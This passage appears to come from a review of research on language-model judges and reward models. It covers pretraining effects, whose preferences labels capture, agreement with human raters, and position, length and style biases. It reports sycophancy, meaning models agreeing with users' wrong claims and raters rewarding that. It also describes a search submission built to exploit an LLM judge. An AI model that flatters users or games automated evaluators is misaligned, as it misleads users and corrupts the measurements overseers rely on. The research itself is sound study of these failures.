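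The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to these words as answers. It appeared in both their chat versions and their pretrained versions, which had not yet gone through preference training. Its presence in the pretrained versions is the strongest evidence that the difference begins in pretraining. Larger models differed in the same way. The researchers compared every Gemma 2 chat model with Llama 3 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairs, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

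Christian and colleagues then tested whether more preference data removes the difference. They trained new reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical comparisons and settings:

| Training data | Difference in agency and communion rankings |
|---|---|
| About 77,000 comparisons, Llama and Gemma | Narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, did not close |
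| 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Llama and Gemma | Smaller with more data; about 100,000 needed to mitigate it |
| About 100,000 comparisons, with Alibaba's Qwen added | Qwen still differed from both Llama and Gemma |
| More than 630,000 comparisons, Llama and Gemma models from another research group | Still large |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because that group used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model. In the other rows, more data seems to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it may not do the same for every pair of base models.

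These results come from one-word answers to an unusual question, while most preference data consists of much longer text. They also show how reward models differ from one another, but not which are closer to people. All ten ranked high on the RewardBench leaderboard, so they predicted its labelled choices well despite the inherited differences. A plausible interpretation is that preference data determines the scores of answers like those the raters compared, while pretraining has more influence on questions that the comparisons rarely covered.

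In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning had a large and early effect. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

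Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two standard datasets changed these positions much less. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in wording, tone and length. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, while reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model left it almost unchanged.

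Bhatia and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the effect on standard data as "minimal to no value drift". On climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points. Still, their finding about the pairs helps explain why a model's earlier leanings can persist, since comparing a well-written answer with a clumsy one provides little information about whether people value freedom or love more. The study measured what models wrote, so it bears on judges only indirectly.

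### Base models and chat models as judges

Giving a base model and its chat version the same judging task seems the most direct way to find out what later training contributes to a judge. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, as part of a larger study of how much of people's taste can be put into words. They collected real decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes a story received on Reddit. Language models scored each text on written criteria, and a separate program used the scores to predict the decision.

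For the comparison, the researchers used the 24 strongest criteria in each of three tasks and tuned the instructions for each judge separately. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the favoured group gets a higher predicted score than one from the other group, so 0.5 is chance.

| Judge | Paper accepted | Public comment answered by a US agency | Story upvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
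| Gemma-3-12B, base | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-12B, chat version | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.570 | 0.638 | 0.601 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.592 |

The chat versions did better in five of six cases. It would be natural to conclude that later training had taught them something about people's preferences, but Spangher and colleagues write, "We do not read the differences as post-training effects." (Post-training is the usual name for everything after pretraining.)

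The researchers' reason is that the base models could barely do the task. To check this, they mixed 30 real texts with 30 made of shuffled words in each batch. A model passed if the probability that it would score a real text above a shuffled one was at least 0.80. The Gemma base model reached 0.75, 0.47 and 0.63 in the three tasks, while its chat version passed all three. The Llama base model passed or came close, but when it wrote out its scores, it used only 0 and 10. Even its chat version gave the same score most of the time. The difference between base and chat models therefore reflects both the ability to follow a scoring instruction and any knowledge of what people like, and this design can't separate the two.

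The base models in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study had little trouble with scrambled text. They only had to continue a sentence with "A" or "B", whereas Spangher and colleagues required a numerical score on a written criterion. The studies also used different models and texts, but the difference in format suggests that chat training teaches models, among other things, to use a judging prompt, and that a base model's failure at scoring is weak evidence of whether it has absorbed people's preferences.

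Even a clear difference between base and chat models would not show that RLHF caused it, because chat models have also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and many through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. To test Zheng and colleagues' explanation, researchers would need to take a model after supervised fine-tuning, give one copy preference training, and compare how well both copies predict human choices. Spangher and colleagues did not do this. Nik Khah and Bahreini had suitable models but compared them on predictability, not on agreement with people.

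The larger study shows that training on people's decisions can teach a model things that a prompted judge misses. A model trained directly on the decisions reached 0.777 for accepted papers, while the best judge scoring the 24 written criteria, under any instructions, reached 0.694. For stories the gap was about 0.14. Some of the trained model's advantage could come from patterns other than quality, but removing many of these patterns did not close the gap. A chat model's preference training does not close it either, perhaps because reviewers and Reddit readers want different things than the people who rate chatbots do.

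### Whose preferences the labels record

Preference labels come from particular people following particular instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, whose labels were not used for training, agreed about 77% of the time.

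This 73% is the rate at which two raters agree, whereas the 73% that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a score gap of 1 is the share of raters who prefer the higher-scored answer. If 73% of raters prefer answer A, two raters chosen at random will both pick A 53% of the time and both pick B 7% of the time, so they will agree only about 60% of the time. For two raters to agree 73% of the time on a typical pair, about 84% of raters must prefer the same answer, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.65. In this simplified case, a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would still disagree with an individual rater about 16% of the time.

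Further training can change whose opinions a language model's answers resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys, and compared the distribution of each model's answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. These models had also had supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

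Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same idea to seven open reward models. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages so that higher-scoring answers received larger shares. For questions with N ordered answers, the similarity between a model and a group is

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where distance is the average number of steps that the model's percentages have to move to match the group's. Suppose that a question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and that a group is split evenly between the first two. A model that puts 100% on the first has to move half of that by one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83.

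The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, almost the reverse of the shift that Santurkar and colleagues found. The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). Elle found no evidence that adding prompts meant to steer the reward models towards a chosen group overcame their biases.

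The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and one measured answers while the other measured scores. Converting the scores into percentages may also matter. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which will resemble those of any group with divided opinions, whichever answer it scores highest. Together, the studies do not support the idea that human feedback moves all models towards the same set of human opinions.

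### Agreement with the user

Raters can also reward qualities that make an answer pleasant without making it better, such as length, style and sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user when a good answer would disagree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five leading chat assistants. The paper also found that, in human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, which suggests that models learn to flatter because people reward it.

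The problem with this explanation is that users are often right, and agreeing with a correct statement is not flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore also classified whether the user's claim was valid. They examined three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as users and chose the more helpful reply. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. In Community Alignment, people from five countries compared four answers at a time. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit support.

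| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta call the preference for agreement weak and say it is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The first claim fits the table, but a weak preference can still affect training. Excluding ties, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If the answers differed in no other way, a reward model fitted to those pairs would score the more agreeable one about 0.36 higher, and reinforcement learning would keep pushing the language model toward agreement.

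The second part depends on the dataset. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it fell to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF but rose to 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena visitors therefore favoured agreement more strongly when the user was wrong about morals or relationships than when the user was right about a fact. In Community Alignment, the difference for these invalid claims was −2.3 points, so people slightly favoured answers that agreed less. Raters' roles and instructions may explain part of this contrast, but the datasets also contain different questions and answers.

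The audit relies on an LLM judge. In two checks, the judge's verdicts on whether a response agreed inappropriately matched human labels for 92% and 93% of items. Using two other judge models gave the same direction of preference in all three datasets, although judges can share errors.

An LLM judge can also introduce sycophancy when its grades replace human feedback in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. They wrote paired grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value, and used the judge's grades to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with a value emphasised agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained with it played down. Randomly chosen values, by contrast, sometimes increased inappropriate agreement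 and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that the wording of a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often it does so in practice.

Human labels are not the only source of the tendency, however. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt includes a statement that a wrong option is the answer. The researchers measured how much each attention head, a small component that moves information between parts of the text, contributed to the model's choice. The heads that carry the stated opinion already contributed in the base model, and post-training strengthened them. The heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed, with the ten strongest having average effects of 0.118 and 0.117 in the two versions.

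A judge working from memory resembles the model in this experiment, since its prompt contains an answer that may be wrong but stated confidently. If the result carries over to judging, later training could leave a judge still able to recall a fact but more likely to agree with an answer that contradicts it.

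## Studies comparing model verdicts with human verdicts

In agreement studies, an LLM judge and a group of people evaluate the same answers, and researchers count how often their verdicts match. These studies measure only the finished judge's behavior, so they don't show whether the agreement comes from knowledge or preference training. The results depend on how researchers treat ties, which people they ask and how good the answers are.

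### The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena results

Zheng and colleagues had six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench. People they counted as experts, 58 in all and mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. For a second comparison, the researchers drew 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had asked their own questions and voted without knowing which models had answered.

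"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defines agreement between two types of judge as the probability that a randomly selected judge of each type will give the same verdict on a randomly selected question. It calculates agreement in two ways. The first includes every verdict and counts GPT-4's as a tie if it changed when the order of the answers was reversed. The second leaves out every comparison in which either judge's verdict was a tie.

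| | All verdicts (chance 33%) | Without ties (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, follow-up question | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, follow-up question | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena visitor | 64% | 87% |

The well-known figure of "over 80%" comes from the right-hand column, which for the first question covers 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the expert agreed on only about a third of the other 484, which involved a tie. Pairs of experts agreed no more often on such comparisons. Part of this disagreement comes from the procedure, because experts had instructions on the voting page to use the tie button sparingly, while contradictory verdicts from GPT-4 counted as ties.

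Agreement also depended on which models had written the answers. With ties excluded, it rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. MT-Bench included many unequal pairs, since LLaMA-13B lost most of its comparisons. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

A model with much less knowledge than GPT-4 also reached high agreement with human votes. Vicuna-13B, a small chat model, had scored 52% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 86% for GPT-4. After Zheng and colleagues trained it on 20,000 Arena votes, it matched other Arena votes 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 87% for GPT-4. The gap was wider with ties included, at 57% to 66%.

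When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. The experts said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better, but the experts may also have given in to a fluent argument. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because the experts saw no counterargument when they agreed with GPT-4.

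### Why a model can match people better than they match one another

On the first question, GPT-4 agreed with experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3.

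No judge can agree with individual people more often than one that always picks the majority's answer. If two experts agree 81% of the time, about 89% of experts must prefer the same answer on a typical pair, by the same calculation used for InstructGPT's raters. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would therefore agree with individual experts about 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, which is above the typical expert's 81% and below this 89% limit.

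AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following that Li, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, allows a fairer comparison. Four people had judged each of about 650 pairs of answers. The researchers compared each person's vote with the majority of the other three, and model verdicts with the same majorities. Individual people matched the majority 65.7% of the time, and the best GPT-4 judge matched it 69.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched it 62.2% of the time.

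A model can agree with a human majority slightly more often than a single person does without having better judgement. If 75% of people prefer answer A, the majority of three randomly chosen people will favour A 84% of the time. A fourth person will agree with that majority 67% of the time (0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16). A judge that picks the more popular answer on 78% of such pairs will agree with it 69% of the time. Each person's vote includes some individual taste and inattention, and a model trained on many people's choices may reproduce less of both.

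In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite two rates of agreement between human raters as signs that human labels are unreliable. The rates are 66% in AlpacaFarm, the project that supplied AlpacaEval's votes, and 63% in MT-Bench. They are not directly comparable, because AlpacaFarm's raters had two options and MT-Bench's had three, which puts chance agreement at about 50% and 33% respectively. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.32 in AlpacaFarm and 0.45 in MT-Bench.

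### Professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, and people who work in those occupations compare the results without knowing who produced them. OpenAI built an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI describes the grader as less reliable than the experts and does not use it to replace them.

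For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote criteria for answers to medical questions, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer meets each criterion. On a set of criteria that physicians had also checked answers against, GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. This result mainly shows that GPT-4.1 can apply a medical standard that physicians have already written, and doesn't show that it could have set the standard itself.

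*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 business problems that 47 European professionals had written from their own experience. For each problem, two experts ranked the six answers by preference, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and checked it against a list of requirements written for that problem. The researchers then had another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, do the same.

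The resulting rankings were compared using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
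| Scores for five qualities | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| List of requirements | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means two experts ranked 67% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.47 means the judge and one expert did so for about 74%.

Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge represents experts better than a single expert does. They consider the higher correlation an artefact of the judge's more spread-out scores. Averaged over the five qualities, the judge gave the best model, Claude Fable 5, 4.54 and the worst, Mistral Large, 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. This can't be the full explanation, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching the scale doesn't change.

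A more likely reason is that the judge was more consistent than the experts about which models were generally better. It ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts. A program that ignored the answers and always ranked the models in that order could also match individual experts fairly often. The study therefore supports using the judge to rank models, but gives less reason to trust its verdict on any one answer.

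### A legal examination

Ranking answers is also easier than deciding whether any of them is good enough. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in a fictional case. The official committee marked the judgments by its usual standards, with 50 out of 100 needed to pass. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the judgments, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

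| Marks from the committee / GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (out of 30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of facts (out of 30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (out of 10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (out of 100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three models, but the committee failed them. GPT-4o and the committee gave two of the models similar marks for language, so most of the difference concerns the law and the facts. The committee found citations of nonexistent articles and of real articles that didn't apply. GPT-4o had the correct analysis in its prompt, so missing legal knowledge is unlikely to be the only cause. It may not have compared the judgments with the analysis closely enough. The committee members admitted that the texts had at first seemed legally sound to them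 too.

This small study used three texts and one judge model from 2024, and newer judges may well do better. It still shows a kind of error that a correlation can miss. GPT-4o agreed with the committee that Bielik, a small Polish model, was the worst of the three, but gave it 77 more marks than the committee did.

### Judgements about human rights

For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and collected answers from four chatbots. Two of the researchers labelled each answer as aligned with the Declaration, misaligned or partially aligned, with a further label for refusals and evasions. The two researchers agreed on 81.9% of a sample of 270 answers.

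Four LLM judges then labelled the answers as aligned or misaligned. GPT-4o-mini, with four examples in its prompt, did best, with a weighted F1 of 89.8%. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of relevant cases it finds, and the weighted version averages the scores for the two classes according to their size. This result does not show that the judge was more reliable than the annotators, because the annotators' figure of 81.9% includes partially aligned answers, which the researchers had removed from the judges' test.

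They examined 711 of these borderline answers separately. Since the judges had to choose one of two labels, the researchers calculated a leniency score, which is the percentage of borderline answers that a judge called aligned minus the percentage it called misaligned. These are the results with detailed instructions and no examples:

| Judge | Weighted F1 | Misaligned answers found | Leniency on borderline answers |
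|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0% | 90% | −24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 82% | −10.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.5% | 79% | +5.8 |
| Fanar | 81.6% | 26% | +81.6 |

The first three judges have nearly the same F1, but they differ by 30 points in how they treat borderline answers. Fanar, a Qatari model, had a high F1 even though it missed about three-quarters of the misaligned answers and its balanced accuracy was only 0.62. This happened because most answers were aligned and Fanar rarely mislabelled those.

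The labels also reflect one reading of the Declaration. The annotators labelled three chatbots' answers misaligned for recommending heavier policing of some neighbourhoods on the basis of crime statistics, because such policing can reinforce discrimination. Other human rights lawyers might disagree. A judge that matches these labels has predicted how strictly the two annotators, who also wrote the questions, apply the Declaration.

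### Search relevance

Search engine researchers have argued about replacing human raters for longer than researchers in most other fields. To compare two engines, they measure how high each one ranks the documents relevant to each query in a set. Trained assessors have traditionally labelled which documents are relevant.

In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), Thomas, Spielman and colleagues at Microsoft collected labels from real searchers, who knew what they were looking for, and used them to choose a prompt for an LLM. They found that the model could be as accurate as human labellers and about as good at identifying the best search systems and the hardest queries. However, simple paraphrases of the prompt changed its accuracy unpredictably.

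In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argues that a model that labels documents as relevant is doing the same job as a search system, so a test based on its labels only measures how closely other systems match it. If a new system finds a relevant document that the model labelled irrelevant, the test counts this as an error. The test therefore cannot show that a system is better than the labelling model.

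Human assessors also make mistakes, so their labels, like a model's, put a ceiling on how good a system an evaluation can recognise. This is less of a problem when the labels come from the person who made the search, because that person largely decides what counts as relevant. A developer can also afford a much more powerful model for labelling a few thousand documents than for answering every query. The model judge's ceiling may then be far above the systems being tested, although it will matter more as those systems improve.

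*LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) responds to a study by Upadhyay and colleagues in which LLM labels ranked the systems in a search competition much as human labels did. Clarke and Dietz describe a submission designed to exploit the automatic evaluation. It sorted its results by an LLM's assessment of them, and it placed much higher under LLM labels than under human ones.

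Imperfect labels can still rank search systems reliably, which is a common defence of using them. In a well-known study from 2000, Ellen Voorhees found that assessors often disagreed about individual documents, yet their labels ranked systems in almost the same order. Errors mostly cancel out over many queries unless they favour one system, and a system built on the same model as the judge will tend to benefit from the judge's mistakes. A high correlation between model and human rankings of past systems is therefore weak evidence about future ones, especially once their developers know how the judge works.

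The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Thomas and colleagues' method still needs human labels to choose the prompt and check the results. Clarke and Dietz's objection is strongest against using LLM labels as the final standard in a public competition, where people have a reason to exploit those labels.

### Whether human verdicts are a sound standard

All these studies treat human verdicts as the standard. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues question this using convergent validity, a concept from the social sciences. A new measure has convergent validity if its results correlate with those of an accepted measure of the same thing, but the correlation proves little if the accepted measure is poor.

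There are reasons to doubt many human ratings of text. A review of twenty years of these ratings found that researchers often left criteria undefined and gave raters vague instructions. When a task is so unclear that human raters are unsure, the correlation between a model judge and the human labels can look artificially high. Model judges also often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a judge's fluency scores may correlate with human fluency ratings partly because good summaries tend to be both fluent and relevant.

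A judge's training data may also include the human labels from popular test sets. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has thoroughly measured how much this inflates judges' results.

Human raters can also be inconsistent. Feng and colleagues tested whether judges gave the same verdict on a pair of answers when the order changed. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs, while human evaluators were inconsistent on up to 33% of pairs in complex tasks. They propose measuring judges by their consistency, which requires no human labels. Across thirteen models, this measure correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. But consistency can't replace accuracy, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

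How much the critique matters depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the developer wants to know which answer people prefer, the judge should predict people's choices, provided the developer has asked the right people in a sensible way. For qualities such as safety or legal soundness, human ratings are only evidence, and the raters can be wrong. Some researchers therefore compare judges' verdicts with those of experts on factual correctness, as Krumdick and colleagues did in *No Free Labels* (2025).

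### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

The best answer to the critique is to accept that human raters are imperfect and ask whether a model would be an acceptable substitute for one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a procedure for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human raters and a modest number of items that they have all labelled.

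The test sets one rater aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining raters. If they tie, both get credit. The model beats the person if a statistical test shows that its success rate is above the person's rate minus a margin, ε. The researchers repeat this for every rater, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them. They suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more money.

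Suppose that the model and the person do equally well on 70 of 100 items, the person does better on 18, and the model does better on 12. Counting ties as successes for both, the person's success rate is 88% and the model's is 82%. The gap is 6 points, but with only 100 items the true gap could plausibly be as large as 15. The model therefore counts as beating this person if the allowed margin is 20 points, but not if it is 10.

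A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. That standard is reasonable for a cheap substitute, as long as readers don't take a pass as proof that the model is as good as an expert. The test also can't detect errors that all the raters share, so it addresses the complaint about loose comparisons better than the one about unsound labels.

Developers can also train a judge to match human ratings more closely. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used 9,615 chatbot replies that three people had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They left four small open models unchanged and trained only 32 vectors placed before the prompt. This improved agreement with the average human rating in all 12 combinations of model and criterion.

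Some of the untrained models had misunderstood the scale. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 with the human ratings (like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement). Reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39. Giving it the detailed guidelines the human raters had used, without any training, raised alpha to 0.64. A model can therefore recognise a quality even when its agreement with people is low, and training that raises agreement may mostly teach it how people use the scale.

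An average also hides disagreement. If half the raters give a reply 1 and half give it 5, a judge trained on the average learns to give it a 3, which nobody chose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, instead trained judges to predict the share of people who would give each verdict. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who give a verdict, q is the probability the judge assigns to it, and the sum runs over all verdicts. Lower is better. If people split 60–40 between two answers, a judge that assigns them 70% and 30% has a KL divergence of 0.02, while one that assigns 99% and 1% has a divergence of 1.18. Both judges choose the majority's answer, so they score the same on accuracy.

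The results on MT-Bench votes were:

| Judge | KL divergence | Matches the most common human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 2.48 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 3.36 | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the most common verdict | 0.83 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the distribution of verdicts | 0.68 | 63.6% |

Ordinary training on the most common verdict produced most of the improvement in KL divergence, probably because it made the judge less overconfident. Training on the distribution of verdicts added a little more. Its advantage over ordinary training was larger on two datasets where five people had labelled each item. On one of them, SNLI, KL divergence was 0.72 with ordinary training and 0.31 with training on the distribution.

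MT-Bench may be a poor test of this method because some pairs have only one human vote. The recorded distribution for those pairs gives 100% to one verdict, even if many other people would have disagreed. Chen and colleagues note that most existing datasets have a single annotation per item, so a judge meant to reflect the range of human opinion will need new labels from several people on each item.

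## Experiments that change an answer's form but not its content

An LLM judge that agrees with human votes may be responding to accuracy, or to length and a confident tone that are correlated with accuracy. Experimenters can separate these by changing one feature of an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed, then checking whether the verdict changes. If the feature should not matter, any change in the verdict is an error, and experimenters can detect it without knowing which answer is better.

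The design works only if the change leaves the content intact. Reversing the order of two answers meets this condition fully. Shortening an answer may not, because cutting half the words usually removes some information.

### The order of the answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases. That figure fell to 11.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of the preference was a reaction to the label "Assistant A".

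Answers this similar are a hard test for a judge, and choosing by position does little harm when both answers are equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used texts that people had already ranked, reports that position bias occurs mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. In *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, reversing the order left the same agent ahead on all five measures, both for a closely matched pair and for a very unequal one.

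Norman and colleagues measured position bias in more recent judges on MT-Bench. Their measure is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the answer shown first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 0.5. Roughly the same calculation on the 2023 results gives 0.38 for Claude-v1 and 0.125 for GPT-4, although those judges compared more similar answers.

| Judge | Position bias |
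|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

A judge can score near zero and still change many verdicts, if the changes favour the first answer as often as the second. Norman and colleagues also counted how often reversing the order changed the verdict. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed most with JudgeBench's labels, changed their verdicts less often there than on MT-Bench. A plausible explanation is that order decides the verdict when a judge can't tell which answer is right. The researchers switched off the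 built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so these judges may do better in normal use.

A judge's position bias can also vary greatly between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the model had a strong one when comparing summaries from SummEval. Order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever came first. Order affected only 142 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdicts, and that model's preference for the second summary was much weaker. A developer therefore has to test a judge on the task it will perform.

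Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.992, and also the largest position bias.

### Length, tone and citations

To test whether judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

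Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the effects of style and factual errors. They started with one model's answers to the questions of Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test in which a judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4. They then changed every answer in one of four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge the new versions:

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
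|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

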